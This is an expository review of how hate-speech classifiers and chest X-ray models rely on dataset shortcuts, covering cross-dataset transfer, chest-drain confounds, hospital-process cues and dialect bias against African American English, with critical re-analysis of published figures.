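Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a separate version of BERT, a widely used language model, on each of four English Twitter datasets and tested each version on all four. They reduced every dataset's labels to abusive or not abusive. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

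| Training data | Waseem–Hovy test | Davidson test | Founta test | OLID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy | 0.876 | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| Davidson | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.745 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.774 |

Each column compares models on the same tweets, and the model trained on the dataset those tweets came from always did best. Its lead ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. The model trained on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, scored far higher on the Founta tweets than on its own, so some test sets are easier than others. OLID and Founta also overlap in content, since searching the Founta data with OLID's search terms returned about 6,600 tweets. The Waseem–Hovy model did worst on the other datasets, but Twitter had by then removed so many tweets that only 17 racist ones were left in its dataset, which made it in effect a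 sexism classifier.

A classifier can transfer well to another platform. Wiegand and colleagues found that one trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.858 on the Founta tweets, close to the 0.873 of one trained on those tweets. By contrast, Arango and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on the Waseem–Hovy tweets scored below 0.10 on comments from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Formspring, and a Twitter model scored 0.15 on YouTube comments. In *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024), classifiers trained on one of ten datasets and tested on the other nine had average weighted F1 scores from 0.363 to 0.656, depending on the training dataset.

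Researchers disagree about what makes a good training set. Swamy and colleagues credit a high share of abusive posts, while Wiegand and colleagues credit near-random sampling and openly abusive language. It is hard to tell who is right because there are few datasets and they differ in many ways at once. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore drew both near-random and topic-based samples from the same source. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with near-random sampling and 0.52 with topic-based sampling. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, it was 0.34 and 0.29, respectively. The source of the text mattered more than the sampling method. But they tested each classifier only on the kind of sample it was trained on, so the study doesn't show how well the topic-trained classifiers would have worked on other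 data.

### Three reasons a score can fall

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) attributes poor results on new platforms to reliance on "domain-specific artifacts", which is one of at least three possible causes.

A cue that signals hate speech in the training data may not do so in another dataset, as when mentions of football no longer correlate with sexism. The classifier then flags harmless posts that contain the cue and misses hateful posts that lack it. Of the three problems, only this one comes from a shortcut.

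Datasets may also define hate differently. Yin and Zubiaga compare the instructions that annotators followed. The Waseem–Hovy instructions counted a tweet as hateful if it used a sexist or racial slur. The Davidson instructions warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The SemEval annotators counted only hatred of women or immigrants. No classifier can match all these labels, because the same tweet can be hateful under one set of instructions and not under another. Narrower definitions cause similar problems. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that what models learned from general hate speech only partly carried over to misogyny.

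Finally, the vocabulary may be new to the classifier. People disguise slurs with odd spellings or replace them with ordinary words such as "Skype" or "banana". A classifier that was not trained on these code words misses the post even if it has learned no misleading cue. In one study that Yin and Zubiaga cite, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the hateful Wikipedia comments and 43% of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. New forms of expression can have the same effect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models for Bangla did well on standard datasets but much worse on implicit hate that used sarcasm or emojis.

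### A large drop without proof of a shortcut

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on the English part of another dataset, MLMA. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431.

Part of this drop comes from the different proportions of offensive posts in the two datasets. OLID has about two harmless tweets for every offensive one, whereas 88.2% of the MLMA test posts counted as offensive. If a classifier catches 68% of offensive posts, as theirs did on OLID, and we assume it correctly clears 90% of harmless ones, its macro-F1 is 0.80 with OLID's proportions but 0.61 with MLMA's, even though its accuracy on each kind of post is unchanged.

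The MLMA posts were hard even for models trained on them, much as the NIH X-rays were hard even for the network trained at NIH. The researchers' best model trained on both OLID and half of the MLMA data reached only 0.538 on the English test posts. The lack of MLMA posts in the training data therefore explains roughly 0.11 of the 0.364 drop.

Ren and colleagues mainly blame differences in labelling standards. OLID's labels emphasise swearing and direct insults, while MLMA's cover many indirect expressions of prejudice. They widened the gap when they converted the labels, by treating every MLMA post not marked purely as "normal" as offensive, including those marked only "fearful". But a model that relied too heavily on swearwords would fail in the same way, so shortcut learning remains a possible cause. Testing this would require new posts labelled by OLID's rules, including harmless posts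 with swearwords and offensive posts without them.

### Random tweets and language models as moderators

Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers on their random tweets, which covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The classifiers' mean average precision, a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on academic datasets but only 9.4% on the random tweets. In this outside test, Jigsaw's released product Perspective scored 58.9% on academic English datasets and 10.1% on random English tweets.

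Much of the gap arises because hate speech is rare. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of 87% when 30% of posts are hateful, but only 10% when 0.7% are. Random ranking would score about 0.7%, so the classifiers had learned something useful. But they confused offensive posts with hateful ones. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier ranked as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. The classifiers did better in languages and countries where the groups targeted in academic datasets more closely matched those targeted on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no significant difference.

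Moderators can adapt large language models to changing definitions of hate speech by putting the rule in the prompt. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that large proprietary models often agree closely with human moderators on explicit toxicity. The two language models that Tonneau and colleagues prompted did worse than the best specialised classifiers, but both were small models from 2024.

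Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models change their answers when the moderation rule changes. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models the same posts under three separate rules, covering strongly offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. On the Civil Comments data, Gemini caught 91% of the posts that broke the wording rule, but its accuracy was 57% because it flagged so many harmless ones. It caught 25% of the posts that broke the intent rule. GPT-5.2 did slightly better, catching 94% under the wording rule with 63% accuracy, and 33% under the intent rule. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language, and they often gave the same answer under the intent and instructions rules when the correct answers differed.

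Some of these errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which the researchers derived from another language model's scores. On one dataset, those labels matched the original ones 86% of the time for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for instructions. Newer models may also follow the rules better. Still, a model that agrees with a benchmark's overall labels is not necessarily applying the rule it was given.

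### How platforms differ from hospitals

Hate-speech and X-ray classifiers fail through the same basic mechanism, in which the way researchers gather data ties an irrelevant cue to the label. But pneumonia is supposed to be the same disease in New York and Indiana, even if hospitals label it differently, while platforms set their own rules about hate. A classifier can therefore be right about a post on one platform and wrong about an identical post on another. The samples also differ. A hospital's own X-rays are usually a reasonable sample of what its doctors will see, but a dataset built by keyword search can be a poor sample even of the platform it came from, which is why classifiers trained on tweets could do so badly on random tweets.

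A platform that wants to know how well a classifier will work has to label a random sample of its own posts by its own rules. The sample must be very large because hateful posts can be rare. Only 31 of the 20,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled from Kenya were hateful.

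## Chest drains and hospital routines: what subgroup audits found

Even when tested on the right population, a model can score well on average and still fail on a group of patients that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification. It arises when one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and location. In one subgroup audit, they found a shortcut in a model that detects collapsed lungs, and later studies found the same shortcut in other models.

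### Why a chest drain gives away the diagnosis

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the main sign is a thin line at the edge of the lung. Some untreated cases end in circulatory and respiratory failure, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors may just monitor a mild case, but they often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out.

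A chest drain on an X-ray usually means that someone has already found the pneumothorax. A model that relies on drains will therefore do best on patients who have already been diagnosed and need it least. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid and may leave one in place after the lung has re-expanded, so a drain doesn't always mean that the patient has a pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays, a research model not used in patient care. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The researchers then labelled the positive test images for drains and found them in 80%. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

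These figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups were compared with the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size, or about 0.91 (0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77). An overall AUC of 0.87 would imply drains in about 59% of the positive images. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) list drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 positive images in the official NIH test set, or 63%. The true share may therefore be lower than 80%, but this would not reduce the gap between the AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77.

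### Three ways to find a hidden subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three audit methods. In the first, an expert decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels the test images accordingly. They did this for a hip-fracture model from Adelaide with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see. This method takes a lot of work and misses any subgroup the expert doesn't think of.

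The second method is to review the model's errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. It takes less labelling, but it depends on what the reviewer notices, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to stand out.

The third method is clustering, in which a program groups images that the model represents similarly and the researchers compare error rates between the groups. When they applied this to the pneumothorax cases, only 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in a low-error one. Clustering needs no subgroup labels, but it can find only groups that the model's internal representation separates, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

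A model may do poorly on a subgroup because the cases are rare, hard to see or badly labelled, rather than because it learned a shortcut. On bone and joint X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal, a network had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Joint disease is harder to see, and the original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal. Subgroups also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography audit, found that distorted breast tissue was associated with more missed abnormalities even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Race and density were not significantly associated with misses.

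An average can also hide a model's complete failure on one diagnosis. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five models that take both images and text on seven findings in NIH X-rays. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, while two others detected 38% and 67% of them. The two failing models' averages were already poor, though, at 53% and 52% on a test where guessing scores 50%. They missed pneumothoraces in patients both with and without chest drains, so a shortcut based on drains does not explain the failure.

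### Why the published gaps are not comparable

The size of a drain gap depends on which patients without pneumothorax a study uses for comparison. A model that detects only drains would have the following AUC.

| Patients with pneumothorax | Patients without pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 1.0 |
| Drain | Drain | 0.5 |
| No drain | No drain | 0.5 |
| No drain | Drain | 0.0 |

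In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) compared two groups of pneumothorax patients, those with chest drains and those without, with people who had no drain. The drain could therefore help their network identify the drained patients but not the undrained ones. The network was trained on Stanford's CheXpert images. On images from the same collection, it had an AUC of 0.85 for drained patients and 0.77 for undrained ones.

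Pedersen and colleagues trained small classifiers on image representations from MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They reported AUCs for pneumothorax of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in patients without. But they also split the patients without pneumothorax by drain, so the presence of a drain could not help the classifiers detect pneumothorax within either group. The gap of 0.028 is therefore not evidence that MedCLIP relies less on drains than earlier networks did.

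The overall AUC of 0.839 does not rule out a large effect from drains. About half of the pairs behind that figure match a patient with a drain to one without. To produce the published numbers, the classifier must have ranked about 85% of these mixed pairs correctly. That average could combine an AUC of 0.90 when the patient with pneumothorax had the drain with one of 0.74 when the other patient did. It could also come from 0.85 in both cases, which would suggest little reliance on drains. Publishing the two figures separately would show how large the effect is.

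The drain labels are another weak point. People labelled drains in the positive images, but a network trained only on patients with pneumothorax labelled the negative ones. It marked drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test images, or 46%. In a Munich collection that people labelled, the share was 13%. The "no drain" group also included some images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues examined five odd images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. The five were not a random sample, so this doesn't give an error rate.

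These automatic labels came from an earlier study by Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. They tested six image-and-text models, including MedCLIP, without further training, by checking whether each image matched "pneumothorax" or "no findings" more closely. On a precision-recall score adjusted for how common the disease is, five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains than without. The abstract reports lower performance without drains for all six, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP, which had detected pneumothorax no better than chance in another test. These gaps are on a different scale from AUC, so they can't be compared with MedCLIP's 0.028 either.

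### A shortcut that works at the next hospital

The hospital cues in the pneumonia study stopped helping when the network was tested on images from elsewhere. Chest drains can still help as a cue, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their Stanford-trained network on NIH images, the AUC was 0.81 for patients with drains, about 0.04 lower than in the internal test, and 0.66 for patients without drains, about 0.11 lower. An external test consisting mostly of patients with drains would have made the network look fairly robust.

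Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran a more complete test in Munich. They used a public version of CheXNet, trained on NIH images, that scores pneumothorax as well as pneumonia. Their 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs included 1,476 with a pneumothorax, 73% of which also had a chest drain. Across all patients, the AUC ranged from 0.72 for the smallest pneumothoraces to 0.82 for the largest.

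The researchers then compared only drained patients who had a pneumothorax with undrained patients who did not, and CheXNet's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. When they compared undrained patients who had a pneumothorax with drained patients who did not, it fell to between 0.48 and 0.59. A model that looked only for drains would have scored zero on the second comparison, so CheXNet was also using other information. But it still performed close to chance when the drains were misleading, even for collapses of more than 2 centimetres.

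Larger collapses among the drained patients can't explain this result, because the gap between lung and chest wall was over 2 centimetres in 26% of the drained cases and 30% of the undrained ones.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit, none of which showed a drain. This is close to where a hospital would most want help, with patients nobody has diagnosed yet. CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in its original publication. On the same X-rays, radiology residents reached 0.964 and residents from other specialties 0.837. The change of hospital alone probably does not explain CheXNet's drop, because its AUCs for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs were higher here than in the original publication. The study did not observe CheXNet in routine use, so it shows a danger to untreated patients rather than actual harm.

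Some shortcuts transfer less well than chest drains. *Mask of Truth* trained networks on Spanish X-rays with the lungs blacked out. The networks detected fluid around the lungs with AUCs of at least 0.85 on similar images, but 0.58 and 0.63 on NIH images. External testing revealed their reliance on a shortcut, but it would reveal reliance on drains only if results were reported separately for patients with and without them.

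### Reducing the effect of drains

One remedy is to train the network on images in which experts have outlined the disease. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared prototypes on X-rays from the same Munich hospital. One prototype, trained with the collapsed area outlined in 47% of the positive images, had an AUC of 0.767 for patients with chest drains and 0.601 for those without. A later prototype, trained with outlines in all the positive images, had AUCs of 0.892 and 0.831. The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, but small collapses remained a problem. The later prototype was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few from Munich, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

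In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) instead correct the scores after training. They built training sets in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and most of the others did not. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and 0.23 where it did not. An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a healthy patient above a sick one.

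Their correction removes the boost that a drain gives to a patient's pneumothorax score. Suppose that 75% of drained patients in the training data have a pneumothorax, but only 25% of undrained ones do. The network learns to start from odds of 3 to 1 for drained patients and 1 to 3 for undrained ones. Dividing the odds by 3 for drained patients and multiplying them by 3 for undrained ones cancels this difference. A score of 0.6 for a drained patient then becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.4 for an undrained patient becomes 0.67, so the undrained patient now ranks higher.

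Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible version of this correction to separate validation images. It brought the AUC to 0.73 on both kinds of test image, so the network had learned something about the lungs that its reliance on drains was masking. The correction also helped when they trained only a classifier on top of large pretrained image models. However, the test set had only 100 images, and the method works only if the hospital knows which patients have a drain.

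A model can also do well without such a correction. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, audited a commercial system that detects up to 124 findings. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest. The researchers compared subgroups with and without drains, among others, and concluded that the system could be resilient to hidden stratification. The result shows that a large performance gap between X-rays with and without drains is not inevitable, but the researchers tested the system on past X-rays, so it does not show how the system affected patients.

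### A gap between men and women

A model's reliance on chest drains can also look like a difference between demographic groups. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women even after training on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) clustered the images and compared the clusters where a research model did best and worst. The share of images with drains differed between these clusters, so the researchers suspected a shortcut. The model did give higher scores to images with a drain, for both men and women, with or without a pneumothorax.

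In the Stanford data, about half of both men and women with pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A network that relies on drains would therefore give misleadingly high scores to a larger share of men without pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes on ordinary test data (p < 0.001), but not after they equalised the share of drains (p > 0.1). This doesn't prove that the gap was gone, and the clusters also differed in patients' other diseases. Still, the result suggests that drains caused much of the difference, and that a remedy aimed only at patients' sex would not address that cause.

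The same method found a possible new shortcut for atelectasis, or partial lung collapse. The researchers labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters for heart-monitor wires. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst cluster had wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with it, the pattern reversed, with 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The researchers did not test whether balancing the images for wires changed the model's performance, so the evidence is weaker than it is for chest drains.

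### Hip fractures and hospital routines

Chest drains are easy to label once someone has noticed them, but hospital routines also affect X-rays in many less visible ways. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models to predict fracture, five patient traits and 14 hospital-process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The models predicted all 20 better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture.

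Hospital-process variables alone, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. This is plausible because staff route patients with suspected fractures differently from those with chronic pain, so a model could score well by recognising the route a patient took.

To test whether their model relied on variables such as age, symptoms and scanner, the researchers changed the test set but not the model. They paired each of the 207 test images that showed a fracture with a similar image that didn't. If the two patients match on those variables, the model can't use them to tell the images apart. The AUC fell as the matching became stricter.

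| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers with and without fracture, chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers would have missed the problem almost entirely if they had matched on age and sex alone. But because they matched on many variables at once, they can't tell from this result which one the model used most.

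It also does not show that fracture models in general rely on hospital routines. Badgeley and colleagues built their model for comparisons rather than accuracy. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, reduced it to ten summary numbers and had only 572 fracture images for training, so the model may have had little chance of detecting fractures. When they repeated the matching on the Adelaide hip-fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model was trained on more fractures and was given a sharper close-up of the hip joint, but there were also fewer variables on which to match its patients.

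Even a legitimate cue, such as the patient's age, causes problems when a radiologist treats the model's score as independent evidence from the image. A radiologist who already knows that an elderly patient has fallen may count the fall twice, once directly and once through the score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with patient data as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the images and patient data together and could account for the overlap.

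## Dialect in hate-speech datasets and the classifiers trained on them

An overall score can hide errors on one dialect, just as it can hide errors on patients without chest drains. Dialect is harder to audit because a tweet comes with no record of its dialect, whereas a radiologist can see whether an X-ray shows a drain. The labels an audit relies on may also be less reliable for one dialect than for another.

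African American English (AAE) has its own grammar. In "I be tripping bruh", "be" marks a habitual action, and in "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak", "done" marks a completed one. Other harmless AAE phrases contain words that outsiders may read as swearing. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but when Sap and colleagues entered both into Perspective, the AAE sentence got a toxicity score of 95% and the other got 6%.

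### Estimating dialect from neighbourhoods

The two main studies of dialect bias both use a method from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and her colleagues started with 59.2 million tweets with locations attached, posted by 2.8 million US users in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it was posted from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets to get a rough demographic profile of the places the user posted from.

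They then fitted a statistical model with a separate vocabulary for each of the four groups. The model repeatedly assigns each word in a tweet to one of the vocabularies, with a probability proportional to this weight (leaving out a small smoothing term):

weight = how common the word is in that vocabulary × (number of other words in the tweet assigned to it + 10 × the group's share of the author's neighbourhood)

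Suppose a one-word tweet comes from a neighbourhood that is 30% black and 70% white, and the word makes up 0.1% of the black-aligned vocabulary and 0.01% of the white-aligned one. The weights are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.01 × 7 = 0.07, so the model assigns the word to the black-aligned vocabulary about 81% of the time. In a longer tweet, the other words also affect the assignment. The average tweet had about nine words, so the neighbourhood matters roughly as much as the rest of the text.

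The results match what linguists know about AAE. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets from users with mostly black-aligned language as in those from users with mostly white-aligned language, and "done" for a completed action was about nine times as common. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more typical of the black-aligned vocabulary.

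The method is much better at identifying a kind of language than at identifying the people who use it. Many African Americans don't write in AAE or do so only sometimes, and some AAE users are not African American. Census data describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, and people who share their location are not typical of all users. When later researchers apply the model to tweets without a location, the score depends only on the words. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE score and being African American in tweets from people who had stated their race.

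When an audit uses a score based on words, a swearword that is more common in black neighbourhoods can raise both a tweet's AAE score and its chance of an "offensive" label. The score and the label would then correlate even if AAE grammar and spelling had no effect on the annotators.

### Labels and false positives in two datasets

Sap and colleagues applied the dialect model to the Davidson and Founta datasets of real tweets, both labelled by paid crowdworkers. They measured the correlation between the AAE score and each label on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. They then trained their own neural classifier on each dataset and measured its false positive rate (FPR) on held-out tweets in AAE and in white-aligned English.

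| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE | FPR, AAE | FPR, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson | None | 4,163 | −0.414 | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None | 53,851 | −0.307 | 4.2% | 30.5% |

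The dialect correlated much more strongly with the milder labels, "offensive" and "abusive", than with hate. To check whether any single word was responsible, the researchers recalculated the correlations without the tweets containing each word in turn. Almost all of the correlations held. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a" or "-as". African Americans typically use this form innocuously, though it can be an insult when an outsider uses it.

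The false positive rate of 46.3% is the share of African American English (AAE) tweets without an "offensive" label that the classifier nevertheless classified as offensive. Some of these carried the "hate speech" label, so they were not all harmless. The classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets, so these false positives can have made up at most 5.7% of them. Tweets without an "offensive" label therefore made up at most 12.3% of the AAE tweets (0.057 / 0.463). At least 87.7% carried the label, compared with 77.4% of the whole dataset. A classifier can lower its training error by predicting "offensive" more often when it detects AAE, just as a network can by predicting pneumonia more often when it detects that an image came from a hospital with many cases.

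Accuracy did not reveal this. It was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE.

The pattern continued outside the two datasets. On tweets from the 2013 collection, the Davidson-trained classifier rated AAE tweets as 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta-trained classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. The gaps were smaller between African American and white users who had stated their race, at 20.0% against 13.5% for the Davidson-trained classifier and 10.8% against 7.4% for the Founta-trained one. This second comparison doesn't use the dialect model, so words shared by the dialect model and the classifier can't have created the gap. For both comparisons, the researchers stated but did not test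 the assumption that harmful tweets are equally common in the two groups.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used public toxicity model. On average, the model scored African American English text as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English and gave it 8.8 times the score for "identity hate". These ratios don't show how many harmless posts would cross a website's toxicity cut-off.

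### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators' ratings depend on what they know about the author. They drew 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and had three separate groups of workers rate them, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

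| What workers saw | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All of the differences from the first group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves.

Because the tweets were the same in every group, this experiment is the most direct evidence that annotators misread AAE. But besides naming the dialect or race, the instructions told workers that certain words, including the "-a" form of the n-word, are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some workers may have followed this hint, and the researchers note that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Nobody established which tweets were offensive, and the sample deliberately included tweets from every label category,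 so some of the lower ratings could be mistakes. The experiment shows that the labels depend heavily on the instructions, but not how many of the original labels were wrong.

### Five datasets and a comparison of tweets that share a word

Thomas Davidson, the lead author of the Davidson dataset, audited it and four other datasets with Bhattacharya and Weber in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using words and short phrases as features. They then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from the 2013 collection by users with mostly black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users with mostly white-aligned language. The table shows how often each classifier assigned each negative label. The ratios come from unrounded rates.

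| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem–Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem | Both | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
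| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The classifiers gave black-aligned tweets the negative label more often in nine of the eleven comparisons. The exceptions are the two racism labels, which the classifiers hardly ever used. Most of the racist examples in those datasets were anti-Muslim rather than anti-black. The size of the gaps is more informative than the published significance tests, which count 1,000 resamples of the same tweets as separate observations. With that method, more resampling would make any difference look more significant.

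A gap could simply reflect different vocabularies, so the researchers ran a second experiment that compared only tweets containing the same word, either the "-a" form of the n-word or "bitch". Each cell below gives the rate for black-aligned tweets, then the rate for white-aligned ones.

| Training dataset | Label | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
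| Davidson | Offensive | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Founta | Hate | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
| Founta | Abusive | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |
| Waseem–Hovy | Sexism | 14.7% / 10.0% | 96.3% / 94.4% |

The Davidson and Founta classifiers gave one of the two negative labels to almost every tweet containing either word, whichever group it came from. The rest of the tweet mostly affected which of the two labels it got. The rest of the tweet mattered more for the sexism label, which the Waseem–Hovy classifier gave to black-aligned tweets with the n-word about one and a half times as often as to white-aligned tweets with the same word.

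Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist among tweets that share a keyword. This is true of several labels, but individual words also contribute to the gaps. The n-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table gives each word's contribution to the original gaps. Together, the two words account for about 40% of the gap in "hate" for both the Davidson and Founta classifiers, but at most a fifth of the gap in "offensive" and about an eighth of the gap in "abusive". Most of the difference comes from other features of the tweets, which could be other swearwords or harmless features of AAE. The study did not examine which.

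### How a classifier can over-predict hate

In the Davidson dataset, the "hate speech" label had a slight negative correlation with African American English (−0.057). Yet the classifier trained on it classified black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.6 times as often as white-aligned ones.

The two results come from different collections of tweets. Davidson's team built the dataset by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary, so annotators were mostly deciding whether a tweet with such a term was hateful or merely offensive. They usually called the AAE tweets offensive. Ordinary tweets seldom contain these terms. For those tweets, how often a classifier predicts hate for a group depends largely on how often the group uses words that the classifier associates with hate.

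Among tweets containing the n-word, for example, the classifier labeled 57.8% of the black-aligned ones and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate, in line with the negative correlation. But the word was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets, so tweets that contained it and were labeled as hate made up 1.30% of all black-aligned tweets (2.25% × 0.578) and 0.10% of all white-aligned ones (0.15% × 0.645).

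The classifier was also poor at separating hate from offensiveness. On held-out tweets from its dataset, its precision for hate was 0.32 and its recall was 0.53. It predicted hate about 1.7 times as often as the annotators had (0.53 / 0.32), and about two thirds of those predictions were wrong by the annotators' labels. The correlation of −0.057 describes the annotators' labels, not the classifier's predictions.

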